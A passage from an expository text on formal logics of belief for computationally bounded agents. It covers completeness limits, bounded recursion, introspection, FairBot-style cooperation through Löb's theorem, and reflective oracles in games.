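This already rules out completeness for infinite sets of premises. If we add to the sentence about Ann the premises "there is at least one thing", "there are at least two things", and so on, no model makes the whole resulting set true, but every finite subset has a model. A proof uses only finitely many premises, so no sound rules can derive a contradiction from the set.

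Theorem 8 in Kaplan and Schubert's paper shows that completeness fails even for finitely many premises. For example, three claims can all be true only in an infinite model: everything has something greater than it, "greater than" is transitive, and no two things are each greater than the other. They therefore cannot all be true if Ann believes of everything that it is friendly. Kaplan and Schubert expect that their rules cannot derive this contradiction. We could add a rule for this case, but completeness would require covering every finite theory that has only infinite models, and no procedure can recognise them all.

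A finite theory can describe a program's run, with an individual for each moment of the run. The theory requires that every moment at which the program has not halted has a later one. If the program halts, the theory has a finite model, which is a record of the run. If the program runs forever, every model contains infinitely many moments. A procedure that determined whether a finite theory has a finite model would therefore solve the halting problem.

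Let T be any finite first-order theory that does not mention Ann, and let T+ be T together with the sentence "Ann believes of everything that it is friendly."

1. If T has a finite model, so does T+. We give each individual a new name and let Ann hear that each is friendly.
2. If T has no finite model, T+ has no model at all.
3. Suppose the observer had a complete proof system. We could alternate between searching for a disproof of T+ and searching through larger and larger finite domains for a model of T. Exactly one search would succeed, and we would know whether T has a finite model.

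No procedure can determine this, so no complete proof system exists. The valid sentences of the observer's logic are not semidecidable, whereas those of ordinary first-order logic are. The difficulty comes from combining Ann's finite memory with the observer's ability to talk about everything there is. Her machine causes no difficulty by itself, since it answers every query immediately.

Not every belief machine makes the observer's logic incomplete. If a machine always answers no, the observer gets a complete logic by adding to first-order logic only the statement that nobody believes anything. Kaplan and Schubert report that an earlier version of their paper claimed incompleteness for a broad class of machines, but that the proof was flawed and the theorem false.

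### Completeness for a restricted language

Theorem 9 restores completeness by excluding the kind of sentence that made the logic incomplete. If a sentence affirms a belief whose content contains x, the observer may not put "for every x" outside that belief. To check this, we first rewrite "for some x" (∃x) as "not for every x not", and "if p then q" as "not p, or q". The sentence affirms a belief if the belief then lies within an even number of negations. In the table, D(x) means that x is a dog.

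| Sentence | In symbols | Permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Ann believes that everything is friendly | B(Ann, ∀x F(x)) | yes |
| Ann believes of something that it is friendly | ∃x B(Ann, F(x)) | yes |
| Ann believes of nothing that it is friendly | ∀x not B(Ann, F(x)) | yes |
| Whatever Ann believes to be friendly is friendly | ∀x (if B(Ann, F(x)) then F(x)) | yes |
| Everyone believes that Fido is friendly | ∀x B(x, F(Fido)) | yes |
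| Ann believes of everything that it is friendly | ∀x B(Ann, F(x)) | no |
| Ann believes of every dog that it is friendly | ∀x (if D(x) then B(Ann, F(x))) | no |

The restriction also rules out disguised versions, such as "everything is identical to something that Ann believes to be friendly". This loss matters because an observer may well want to say that a guard knows every entrance to a building.

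Within the restricted language, Kaplan and Schubert's rules are refutation complete for every machine that meets their constraints. These now include a fourth, which requires infinitely many names that the machine does not treat specially. Suppose the observer knows that Ann believes of something that it is friendly, but does not know what the thing is. To simulate her, the observer calls it C and tells a copy of her machine that C is friendly. The copy's answers would be misleading if the machine could believe something friendly only when it was named Fido. The machine may still treat other names, such as numerals, specially.

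To prove the theorem, Kaplan and Schubert build a model for any permitted sentence from which the rules derive no contradiction:

1. They break the sentence into its parts, keeping both halves of each "and" and a consistent half of each "or". They introduce a new variable for each "for some", and apply each "for every" to every term in the language.
2. The last operation can produce infinitely many sentences. But the restriction prevents it from changing the content of any affirmed belief, so only finitely many sentences appear as beliefs of each agent.
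3. They give each agent the state that a new machine reaches after it receives those sentences.
4. The machine must believe all of them, since otherwise negative simulative inference would have produced a contradiction. It also believes nothing that the agent is supposed not to believe, since otherwise positive simulative inference would have produced one.

If Ann believed of everything that it was friendly, the second step could give her infinitely many beliefs, and no sequence of TELL operations could finish storing them.

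The fourth step also depends on a total ASK function. The sceptical agents described earlier believe a report that a program halts exactly when they have heard it and it is true. Their ASK function runs forever on a report about a program that never halts. If each report is a single statement with no names in it, these agents satisfy all four constraints. "Ann believes that program 8 halts" is a permitted sentence, and it is satisfiable exactly when program 8 halts. Refutation complete rules would therefore let us confirm every case of non-halting, which is impossible. So Theorem 9 does not extend to all machines whose derivations may run forever.

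Completeness does extend to machines that accept everything they hear, such as the program that searches for proofs from the axioms of Q. The negative rule never applies to such a machine, and the positive rule still gives proofs that others can check, even though ASK may run forever. So an undecidable belief set does not prevent completeness if the observer never has to show that a derivation does not exist.

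### Infinitely many base beliefs

Konolige proved in his thesis that his logic of belief is sound and complete, whatever deduction rules the agents use. The version that Moore and colleagues reprint avoids the problem with Ann because every belief must be a self-contained sentence. The observer can say that Ann believes that everything is friendly, but cannot say of each thing that Ann believes it is friendly. Konolige also developed a fuller logic that allows such statements, and according to Kaplan and Schubert, its completeness depends on letting agents have infinitely many base beliefs.

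An agent with no deduction rules believes only its base beliefs, like Ann, who believes only what she has heard. But in Konolige's fuller logic, such an agent can believe of each thing in an infinite world that it is friendly, because its base can contain a separate sentence for each thing. The sentence that had only finite models for Kaplan and Schubert therefore has infinite models too in this logic, so the proof of Theorem 8 fails.

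Infinite bases also repair the model-building argument. If the observer's assumptions give an agent infinitely many beliefs, we can put them all in its base. Each deduction rule takes finitely many premises, so any derived belief depends on finitely many base beliefs. If the agent derived something that the observer had assumed it did not believe, the observer could have found the contradiction from those finitely many beliefs.

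Kaplan and Schubert think that Konolige's logic is complete only because it admits situations that could never arise, in which an agent has stored infinitely many facts. A defender could reply that an agent can store an infinite set of sentences as a pattern. For instance, the induction principle of Peano arithmetic supplies a separate axiom for every formula, but a short program can recognise all of them. This reply defends only some infinite bases, however, because Konolige's model also allows bases that no program could list, and no agent could store those even as a pattern.

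The observer's conclusions remain reliable under the idealisation. Konolige's logic covers agents with finite bases, so whatever an observer proves about all its agents is true of these too. The observer loses only some conclusions that hold because real bases are finite. Kaplan and Schubert's rules also miss these conclusions, which is why they call the difference in completeness "not very significant". For example, if Ann believes of everything that it is friendly, and the world satisfies the three claims about "greater than", neither logic yields a contradiction. Kaplan and Schubert count this as a missing proof, but on Konolige's account there is no contradiction to prove. His theorem shows that his rules can prove everything that holds for bases of every size, but not that an observer can prove every truth about finite agents.

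### Proving that an agent cannot derive something

An observer often needs to show that an agent lacks a belief. Konolige (1982), in *Circumscriptive Ignorance*, gave a partial account of how to infer this from the limits on what the agent has to work with, and applied it to the wise men puzzle. The logic that Moore and colleagues reprint develops the idea with an operator, (S : Γ)p, which means that agent S's rules derive p from the set of sentences Γ. To say that Γ is all the information S has about p, the observer states:

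(S : Γ)p if and only if S believes p.

This means that S believes p if and only if Γ is enough to derive p. Konolige notes that the ordinary belief operator cannot express the "only if" half, which limits what S believes.

Two rules govern the operator. The observer may conclude that (S : Γ)p is true if S's rules derive p from Γ, and that it is false if they do not.

In one of Konolige's examples, Sue's only information is P and "if P then Q", and the observer wants to show that she does not believe an unrelated statement, R. If she did, the statement about her information would imply that her rules derive R from P and "if P then Q". But her rules are sound, and R can be false when both are true, so no such derivation exists. The rule for underivable sentences then gives a contradiction, so the observer concludes that Sue does not believe R.

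When Konolige describes agents' reasoning in the same format as the observer's proofs, the rule for derivable sentences no longer has to mention derivability, because the observer can write out the agent's derivation as part of the proof. The rule for underivable sentences still has to mention it, because there is no derivation to write out.

Konolige's completeness theorem covers both rules. If the agents' rules make derivability decidable, a procedure can check the resulting proofs, because it can confirm each use of the rule for underivable sentences by running the decision method. If derivability is only semidecidable, that rule has a premise that no procedure can always confirm. The following argument, which is derived from the rule as stated and is not a theorem in Konolige's paper, shows that replacing the rule with something easier to check would not help.

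Suppose that derivability by S's rules from finite sets of sentences is semidecidable but not decidable. Suppose also that some sound proof system with mechanically checkable proofs proves "not (S : Γ)p" whenever this is true and Γ is finite. Given any finite Γ and any p, we alternate between two searches.

1. One search goes through all the derivations that S's rules allow from Γ and stops if it reaches p.
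2. The other goes through all possible proofs and stops if it finds one of "not (S : Γ)p".

If S's rules derive p, the search through derivations succeeds, and the search through proofs does not because the system is sound. If they do not derive p, the search through proofs succeeds. By the alternation argument, derivability would then be decidable, which contradicts our assumption. So every such proof system fails to prove some truth about what S cannot derive. These truths are also valid, because what S's rules derive from Γ is the same in every model.

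We can construct a true sentence that the observer's logic cannot prove. Take the agent that traces programs and has no base beliefs, and let N be a program that searches for a proof in this logic that the agent cannot derive "N halts", and halts if it finds one. If N halted, the agent could derive "N halts" by tracing N's run, so the logic would have proved something false. Since the logic is sound, N never halts. The agent therefore cannot derive "N halts", but the logic cannot prove this. Our argument establishes it by relying on the logic's soundness. We could add the sentence as a new axiom, but the same construction would then yield another true sentence that the extended logic cannot prove.

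An observer can still prove many particular cases, as Konolige did for the wise men. The observer can also assume that the agent lacks a belief until finding a derivation of it. Like the halting guesser's answers, the observer's answer is eventually correct in every case, but the observer may never know that it is final.

### Deductive algorithmic knowledge

Pucella meets the same obstacle in his logic of deductive algorithmic knowledge. Each state of the world includes a finite set of observations, which are the agent's base beliefs. Ob(p) means that the agent has observed p. Xφ means that the agent explicitly knows φ, that is, its deduction rules derive φ from its observations. Kφ means that the agent implicitly knows φ, that is, φ holds in every state where the agent has the same observations.

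The axioms that Pucella obtains from an agent's rules are complete for agents that have at least those rules, but not for agents that have exactly those rules. For the latter, "not Xψ" is valid if the rules can never derive ψ from any observations, but the axioms cannot prove it because they cover only what the agent can derive. Pucella shows that the axioms do prove every valid formula that only affirms explicit knowledge, meaning that X appears only within an even number of negations, ignoring any X inside another. One such formula is "if the agent has observed p, then it explicitly knows ψ".

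Pucella also asks how hard it is to determine whether a formula is satisfiable. If we may choose any deduction rules, the problem is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions can be checked in polynomial time, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest of these. Satisfiability for ordinary propositional logic is already NP-complete, and explicit knowledge adds little difficulty because we can choose the rules to fit the formula. If the formula says that the agent explicitly knows ψ, we can give the agent a rule that derives ψ.

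With a fixed set of rules, the problem is at least as hard as any in NP. Pucella proves that it is NP-complete if derivability under those rules is itself in NP and the number of observations the agent makes is polynomial in the length of the formula. The eavesdropper's rules for taking messages apart meet the first assumption, because each step of a derivation needs only parts of what he already has or wants to obtain, and such derivations take polynomial time to find.

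The limit must apply to the total length of the observations. Pucella defines it in terms of their number, but his proof relies on their length. Suppose an agent can observe complete records of program runs, and has rules that derive "program i halts" from any correct record of program i halting. Checking a record takes polynomial time, so the agent answers every query quickly. But "the agent explicitly knows that program i halts" is satisfiable exactly if program i halts, because otherwise there is no such record to observe. One observation is enough, but it can be arbitrarily long. Without a limit on length, satisfiability is undecidable for this agent. No proof system can be complete for it either, because "the agent does not explicitly know that program i halts" is valid exactly if program i runs forever. As with Ann's machine, the observer's logic can be incomplete even if the derivation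 process is total.

With two or more agents and no fixed rules, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete. If each agent has a fixed set of rules that is easy to apply, Pucella shows only that the problem is PSPACE-hard and solvable in exponential time.

Pucella observes that reasoning in the logic can be arbitrarily difficult if an agent's rules make derivability undecidable. The formula "the agent has observed p₁ to pₙ and does not explicitly know ψ" is satisfiable exactly if the rules do not derive ψ from p₁ to pₙ, because new observations never remove explicit knowledge. A procedure that decided satisfiability would therefore also decide derivability, which is impossible for such an agent. The same is true if the observations are limited to p₁ to pₙ.

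## What happens when agents derive beliefs about beliefs?

Carol knows that Ann believes Fido is a terrier. Carol can run Ann's rules and come to believe that Ann believes Fido is a dog. But Ann may have beliefs about Bob, so Carol may have to simulate Ann simulating Bob, and so on. Carol's derivation process may run forever on questions about belief, even if it answers every question about dogs.

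### Extending a total process to belief

In *A Deductive Model of Belief*, Konolige considered a belief subsystem that answers every query in its language. He found that we cannot always extend such a subsystem with sentences about belief that each describe what another subsystem would derive.

An example shows how the extension can fail. Let A stand for "Ann believes that" and B for "Bob believes that", and let p be the sentence "Fido is a terrier". ABp means that Ann believes that Bob believes that Fido is a terrier. Suppose Carol has finitely many base beliefs of this kind, and finitely many rules that each replace a string of letters at the front of a sentence. One rule might let her derive BAφ from ABφ, for any sentence φ. A theorem that J. Richard Büchi published in 1964 implies that if Carol applies her rules only to whole sentences, some procedure can answer every query about her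 beliefs.

Now suppose Carol assumes that Ann and Bob use the same rules as she does. Whenever the rules lead from φ to ψ, she can also go from Aφ to Aψ and from Bφ to Bψ. If her only base belief is AABp, she can reason as follows:

1. Ann believes ABp. By the rule, Ann also believes BAp, so Carol derives ABAp.
2. ABAp begins with AB, so Carol applies the rule to the whole sentence and derives BAAp.

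Carol could not have started without simulating Ann, because AABp begins with AA and the rule needs AB.

This rule only rearranges letters, so Carol's derivations still end. But other finite sets of rules let her trace any program. A string of As and Bs can encode a computer's memory, and each step of a program changes only a small part of it. Since Carol can now change letters anywhere in the string, her rules can carry out these steps. A procedure that answered every query about her beliefs would therefore solve the halting problem. Emil Post and Andrey Markov independently proved in 1947 that rules for rewriting strings can be undecidable in this way.

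Konolige's second result was that any extension that exists is decidable. In his 1983 model, a subsystem must answer every query, so an extension that is itself a subsystem must do so too. His third result was that the theory of such extensions, which contains whatever is true of all of them, need not be decidable. Similarly, a procedure can check whether a first-order sentence is true in any given finite model, but no procedure can always determine whether one is true in all finite models.

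### Bounded recursion

Konolige's remedy was bounded recursion, which limits how many levels deep one agent can simulate another. Suppose Carol's limit is one level. She can apply her rules to whole sentences and to what Ann or Bob believes, but not to what Ann believes that Bob believes. She can get from AABp to BAAp, but she can derive nothing from AAABp because her first step would have to apply a rule two levels down.

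With any fixed limit, a procedure can again answer every query about Carol's beliefs. Applying a rule inside a sentence has the same effect as applying a longer rule at the front. For example, applying the rule from ABφ to BAφ inside one of Ann's beliefs is the same as applying a rule from AABφ to ABAφ at the front. A fixed limit requires only finitely many of these longer rules, so Büchi's theorem applies.

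The limit also makes Carol underestimate agents as capable as herself. If Ann also has a limit of one level, she can apply the rules to what she thinks Bob believes. Carol would have to go two levels down to predict the result. Her conclusions about Ann are still correct, but she misses some of Ann's beliefs.

### Depth as a property of each agent

In *Depth-bounded Epistemic Logic*, Arthaud and Rinard (2023) give each agent a depth, which limits the modal depth of the sentences it can know. A sentence's modal depth is the largest number of knowledge operators nested inside one another. "Fido is a terrier" has depth 0, "Bob knows that Fido is a terrier" has depth 1, and "Bob knows that Carol knows that Fido is a terrier" has depth 2. An agent knows a sentence if the sentence is true in every world the agent considers possible and the agent's depth is at least the sentence's. An agent of depth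 1 can therefore know what Bob knows about Fido, but not what Bob knows about Carol's knowledge.

An agent's depth can differ from world to world, so agents can be unsure of their own depth or someone else's. The language can express this uncertainty, as in "Ann knows that if Bob has depth at least 5, then Bob knows p."

The muddy children puzzle shows how much depth a problem can require. Some children have mud on their foreheads, and each can see every forehead but their own. Their father says that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether any of them know they are muddy. If only Ann and Bob are muddy, both answer no the first time. Ann then reasons that if she were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and known at once that he was muddy. She can conclude that she is muddy too only because she can reason about what Bob knows.

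Arthaud and Rinard prove that with k muddy children, a child who solves the puzzle must have depth at least k − 1 and know it. In their logic, a public announcement reduces a listener's depth by the announcement's own depth. "Nobody knows yet" has depth 1, and the muddy children need to hear it k − 1 times. A child also has to rely on others having enough depth. It is enough for the child to have depth k − 1 and know it, to know that another child has depth at least k − 2, and so on down a chain.

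Without depth limits, these agents' logic is a standard propositional logic of knowledge, which is already decidable, so unlike Carol they do not need a limit to make it so. With two or more agents, determining whether a sentence is satisfiable is PSPACE-complete in both the depth-bounded logic and the standard one. The limit makes the agents more realistic in one respect, but they still know every logical consequence of their knowledge that is within their depth.

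### Beliefs about one's own beliefs

Someone who plans to look up Smith's phone number must first realize that they do not know it. Positive introspection means that if an agent believes φ, it also believes "I believe φ". Negative introspection means that if an agent does not believe φ, it believes "I do not believe φ".

Kaplan and Schubert describe how a belief machine could answer questions about its own beliefs by querying itself. When someone asks it about "I believe φ", it runs ASK on φ and returns the same answer. For "I do not believe φ", it returns the opposite answer. They add the word "me" to the language because a machine that only manipulates symbols cannot tell which names refer to itself.

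If ASK can run forever, this method still gives positive introspection, since the self-query returns yes whenever the machine believes φ. But it does not always give negative introspection, because if the machine does not believe φ, the self-query may never return, and the machine then never comes to believe "I do not believe φ".

A better method would not solve this problem in general. If an agent's belief set is semidecidable, and the agent believes "I do not believe φ" exactly when it does not believe φ, then its belief set is decidable. To find out whether the agent believes φ, we alternate between trying to confirm that it believes φ and trying to confirm that it believes "I do not believe φ". Exactly one of these attempts will succeed, so the procedure always ends with an answer.

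The word "exactly" requires both negative introspection and what Kaplan and Schubert call negative faithfulness, which means that an agent is right whenever it believes "I do not believe φ". Either is easy to satisfy alone. An agent that believes "I do not believe φ" for every φ has negative introspection but is often wrong, and an agent that never believes such a sentence is trivially faithful. A consistent agent with both positive and negative introspection must also be faithful. If it believed φ, it would believe "I believe φ", so it could not also believe "I do not believe φ".

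The agent that traces programs, for example, cannot correctly recognise everything it does not believe. If it did, anyone could confirm every case of non-halting by waiting for beliefs such as "I do not believe that program 8 halts". Similarly, if a consistent agent believes Q and all its consequences, and its belief set is semidecidable, then the agent cannot be both positively and negatively introspective.

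Agents in step logic avoid the difficulty because they note only which beliefs they lacked one step earlier. They cannot tell from this whether they will derive a missing belief later.

### Why introspection disrupts simulation

Negative introspection is a problem for an observer using simulative inference, even if ASK always halts. Kaplan and Schubert show that it conflicts with the finite basis constraint, which their proof for simulative inference requires. Under that constraint, a machine must keep all its initial beliefs in every later state. If it does not initially believe φ, negative introspection makes it believe "I do not believe φ". It must keep this belief even after it learns φ, when the belief is false.

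Suppose Ann has heard that Fido is a terrier and that Rex is a poodle. The observer knows only about the first belief, so they tell a copy of Ann's machine that Fido is a terrier. If they ask the copy about "I do not believe that Rex is a poodle", it queries itself about Rex and answers yes. The observer wrongly concludes that Ann believes she has no such belief.

The negative rule, which identifies sentences that no agent can believe together, remains sound for some of these machines. It can replace the positive rule if the machine has negative introspection and negative faithfulness. For example, suppose Ann believes that Fido is a terrier and that terriers are dogs, and the observer wants to show that she believes that Fido is a dog.

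1. The observer assumes that Ann does not believe that Fido is a dog. By negative introspection, she believes "I do not believe that Fido is a dog".
2. The observer tells a new copy all three sentences. Since the copy derives that Fido is a dog, it answers no when asked about "I do not believe that Fido is a dog".
3. By the negative rule, no agent can believe all three sentences, so the assumption was false. Ann believes that Fido is a dog.

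The rules in Konolige's deduction structures cannot produce negative introspection. Each rule derives a belief from other beliefs, so no rule can use the absence of a belief as a premise.

### Programs that simulate each other

When two agents each try to predict the other, neither one's answer is available before the other's. A standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, uses these payoffs, with the first player's listed first:

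| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| First defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's source code.

Ann could write a program that runs her opponent's program and copies its choice. If the opponent's program always cooperates or always defects, Ann's program makes the same choice and halts. But if Bob writes the same program as Ann, her program runs Bob's, which runs a copy of Ann's, which runs a copy of Bob's, and so on forever. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection would both be consistent with each program copying the other, but neither program ever makes a choice.

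Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, describes a remedy in which each program sometimes acts without simulating its opponent. Suppose it cooperates immediately with probability 1/10 and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the resulting choice. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations ends as soon as one copy acts without simulating. On average this takes nine simulations, and the chance of needing 50 or more is about 0.5%. The last copy cooperates, so every program above it cooperates too. However, the program also cooperates one time in ten with an opponent that always defects. Unlike bounded recursion, this method has no fixed depth limit, but it still halts with probability 1.

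### Agents that search for proofs about each other

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaces simulation with proof. Its agent FairBot cooperates if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that the opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If PA proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

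Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each needs a proof about the other before it will act. This follows from a theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955. Let □φ be the arithmetical sentence "PA proves φ". Löb's theorem states that if PA proves "if □φ, then φ", then PA proves φ.

To prove the theorem, we assume that PA proves "if □φ, then φ". We then construct a sentence L that refers to its own provability, so that PA proves L equivalent to "if □L, then φ".

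1. Suppose PA proves L. Then it proves "if □L, then φ". It also proves □L, because it can check its own proof of L. From these it proves φ.
2. PA can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "if □L, then □φ".
3. By our assumption, PA also proves "if □φ, then φ". It therefore proves "if □L, then φ", which is equivalent to L, so it proves L.
4. Since PA proves L, it also proves □L. From "if □L, then φ", it then proves φ.

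Now let X be "Ann's FairBot cooperates with Bob's" and Y be "Bob's FairBot cooperates with Ann's". By the definition of FairBot, PA proves that □Y implies X and □X implies Y. If PA proves "X and Y", it proves each part, so both agents cooperate. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves "if □(X and Y), then X and Y". By Löb's theorem, PA proves "X and Y". Each agent therefore has the proof it needs and cooperates.

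The two agents do not need the same source code. By contrast, an agent that cooperates only with exact copies of itself will defect against a version that differs by a single comment.

### Predicting the outcome without running the search

FairBot would not always halt if it were run as a program with an unlimited proof search. Against DefectBot, which always defects, it would search forever, because Peano arithmetic, if consistent, cannot prove that DefectBot cooperates. Barasz and colleagues avoid this by defining the agents as logical formulas. They show that an observer can still compute the outcome for what they call modal agents, whose choices depend only on what is provable about their opponents.

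The calculation assigns each sentence a truth value at levels 0, 1, 2 and so on. At any level, □φ is true if φ is true at every lower level. There are no levels below 0, so □φ is always true at level 0. Each agent's choice eventually stops changing as the level increases, and this final choice is the actual outcome.

The table includes another of their agents, PrudentBot, which defects against CooperateBot, an agent that cooperates whatever its opponent does. PrudentBot cooperates only if both PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it and PA with the added axiom "PA is consistent" proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

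| Agent and opponent | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |
| FairBot against DefectBot | cooperates | defects | defects |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | cooperates | cooperates | defects |

FairBot cooperates with DefectBot at level 0 because □φ is true at that level even when φ is false. FairBot defects at level 1 because DefectBot defected at level 0.

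PrudentBot needs the extra axiom to cooperate with another PrudentBot, because it must first prove that the other one defects against DefectBot. This requires showing that PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. If PA is consistent, it cannot show this, because doing so would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

### A search that always ends

Critch makes the search finite with FairBotₖ, which checks every possible proof of at most k characters. It cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, and otherwise defects. It always halts, because there are only finitely many strings of that length. Two copies of FairBotₖ defect if k is too small for any useful proof, but cooperate if k is very large. Critch reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists about the large-k case, and all of them initially gave the wrong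 answer.

The ordinary version of Löb's theorem is not enough to show this, because the proof it guarantees could be longer than k characters. Critch proves a version for bounded searches. Suppose p(k) is a statement about a number k, and f is a computable function that grows fast enough. If the system proves that, for every k, p(k) is true whenever it has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then the system proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. To apply this to the game, we let p(k) be "two copies of FairBotₖ cooperate" and let f(k) be k.

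This result is consistent with the earlier example of an agent that gives up each search after a thousand steps. That agent missed a consequence of its beliefs because the obvious proof had to include every step of its search. The proof that two FairBots cooperate uses a general argument about k, so it has to include the number k but not the steps of either search. Writing k takes far fewer than k characters (10¹⁰⁰ has about 330 binary digits).

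FairBotₖ would still be impractical if it checked every string, because an alphabet of 50 characters gives about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of length 100. Levine reports that Duclaux and colleagues have checked cooperation of this kind in Lean 4, a language for computer-verified proofs, and have automated writing cooperation proofs for pairs of programs. But no one has calculated how large k must be for a specific proof system, which Levine lists as an open problem. Solving it would require checking one of the conditions of Critch's theorem and using a repaired version of the cooperation argument.

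### Oracles that can answer at random

Proofs can help agents coordinate, but in some games no prediction of the players' choices is consistent. In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. If each could predict the other's definite choice, the second player would choose the opposite of the first, but the first would then choose the same as the second. An oracle is a device that answers questions a program may be unable to answer. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano note in *Reflective Oracles* (2015) that an oracle for the halting problem would not help, because a machine with this oracle can predict ordinary programs but not, in general, other machines that use the same oracle.

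Fallenstein and colleagues instead describe an oracle that answers questions about machines that use it. A query names a machine and a probability p. The oracle returns 1 if the machine outputs 1 with probability greater than p, and 0 if the probability is less than p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. They prove that an oracle can satisfy these conditions for every machine that halts with probability 1 and outputs 0 or 1.

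Suppose a machine queries the oracle about whether it will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always returned 1, the machine would always output 0, so the oracle's answer would be wrong, and always returning 0 would be wrong for the same reason. But if the oracle returns 1 half the time, the machine outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

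The same method works for Matching Pennies. Let g be the probability that the first player chooses heads and h the probability that the second does. The first player uses the oracle to check whether h is above 1/2, and chooses heads if it is. The second checks whether g is above 1/2, and chooses tails if it is.

- If h is above 1/2, the first player always chooses heads. The second player therefore always chooses tails, which makes h equal to 0.
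- If h is below 1/2, the first player always chooses tails. The second player therefore always chooses heads, which makes h equal to 1.
- The only remaining possibility is that h is 1/2. Then g must be 1/2 as well, since any other value would make the second player's choice certain.

Each player makes one query and halts. Their choices form a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player could do better by changing only their own strategy. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that this holds in general for players who use the oracle to choose the action with the highest expected payoff.

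### Machines that may not halt

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) extends the oracle to machines that may run forever. Suppose a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 with probability 0.5, and runs forever with probability 0.2. The oracle must return 1 for any p below 0.3 and 0 for any p above 0.5. Between these values it may return either, as if it had divided the remaining 0.2 between the two outputs.

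This freedom means that a query always gets an answer, but the answer need not show whether the machine halts. Leike and colleagues prove that no program can solve the halting problem with every such oracle. Their proof uses a reflective oracle that is limit computable, which means that a procedure can approximate its answers with guesses that eventually settle. A program that could solve the halting problem with this oracle could also calculate when the guesses had settled. A machine could then calculate the oracle's answer about itself and do the opposite, and the oracle could not avoid the contradiction by answering at random.

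To construct a limit computable oracle, Leike and colleagues consider increasingly long lists of queries. At stage k, they assign each of the first k queries a probability of answering 1, using multiples of 1/2ᵏ. At stage 3, for example, each of the three queries has nine possible probabilities, which gives 729 combinations. They run the machines in these queries for k steps and reject any combination that breaks the oracle's conditions. They try to extend a remaining combination at the next stage, and if every extension is rejected, they go back and try another. Any combination that cannot be extended indefinitely is ruled out at some finite stage, so the choice for each query eventually stops changing.

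No reflective oracle is computable, so an agent that relies on one halts only because the oracle supplies answers that no program could compute. If we replace the oracle with the approximation, the agent can act at any time, but it cannot always tell whether the approximation's answers match the oracle's.

### Learning about agents like oneself

A Bayesian agent faces a related problem when it tries to learn about another agent like itself. It starts with a set of hypotheses and updates their probabilities as it gains evidence, so it needs a hypothesis that describes the other agent. But as Leike and colleagues observe, a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than anything it has hypotheses about.

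Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, explains that the predictions of Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method that considers every computable pattern, are in general only limit computable. A halting oracle makes them computable, but programs that use this oracle can produce new patterns, and those programs cannot compute the best predictor for the larger set. The same happens with every oracle whose answers are never random. A reflective oracle ends the regress because the best predictor for the machines that use it is one of those machines. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) proves that a related oracle exists for agents that are part of the world they predict.

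Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that Bayesian players in a repeated game learn to play close to a Nash equilibrium if each gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. The grain of truth problem is to find a large set of strategies in which players can meet this condition, because a player who considers every strategy in the set has a best response that is also in the set.

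Small sets of strategies that contain the best response to any beliefs about which of them the other player will use are easy to find. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, one such set consists of the strategies that cooperate until some chosen round, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. But if we add the strategy of copying the other player's last move, the best response may no longer be in the set.

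*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses a reflective oracle to obtain a set of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best responses to beliefs about the whole set. It reports that the 2016 paper did not fully formulate or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's version of the problem, and it supplies one. In this solution, players who know the rules of a computable repeated game eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium.

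Bayesian players who do not know the rules may avoid risky experiments and so never learn the rules. Wyeth and colleagues therefore use Thompson sampling, in which a player picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acts for a while as if it were true. With such strategies, the probability that each player plays close to a best response tends to 1. Some of these strategies are limit computable.

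These results require all the players to use the same oracle, which Wyeth and colleagues acknowledge is hard to justify. Suppose two drivers approach each other on a narrow road, and each must keep left or right. Both keeping left is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both keeping right. Some reflective oracles lead both drivers to keep left, while others lead both to keep right. If the drivers consult different oracles, they can crash even though each gets an answer to every query.

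The assumption is easier to defend for an agent that predicts only itself. Wyeth and colleagues describe an agent that chooses its next action by predicting its own later actions instead of planning them in advance. It can use a single oracle for its beliefs about itself and its environment, even if nothing else in that environment uses an oracle.
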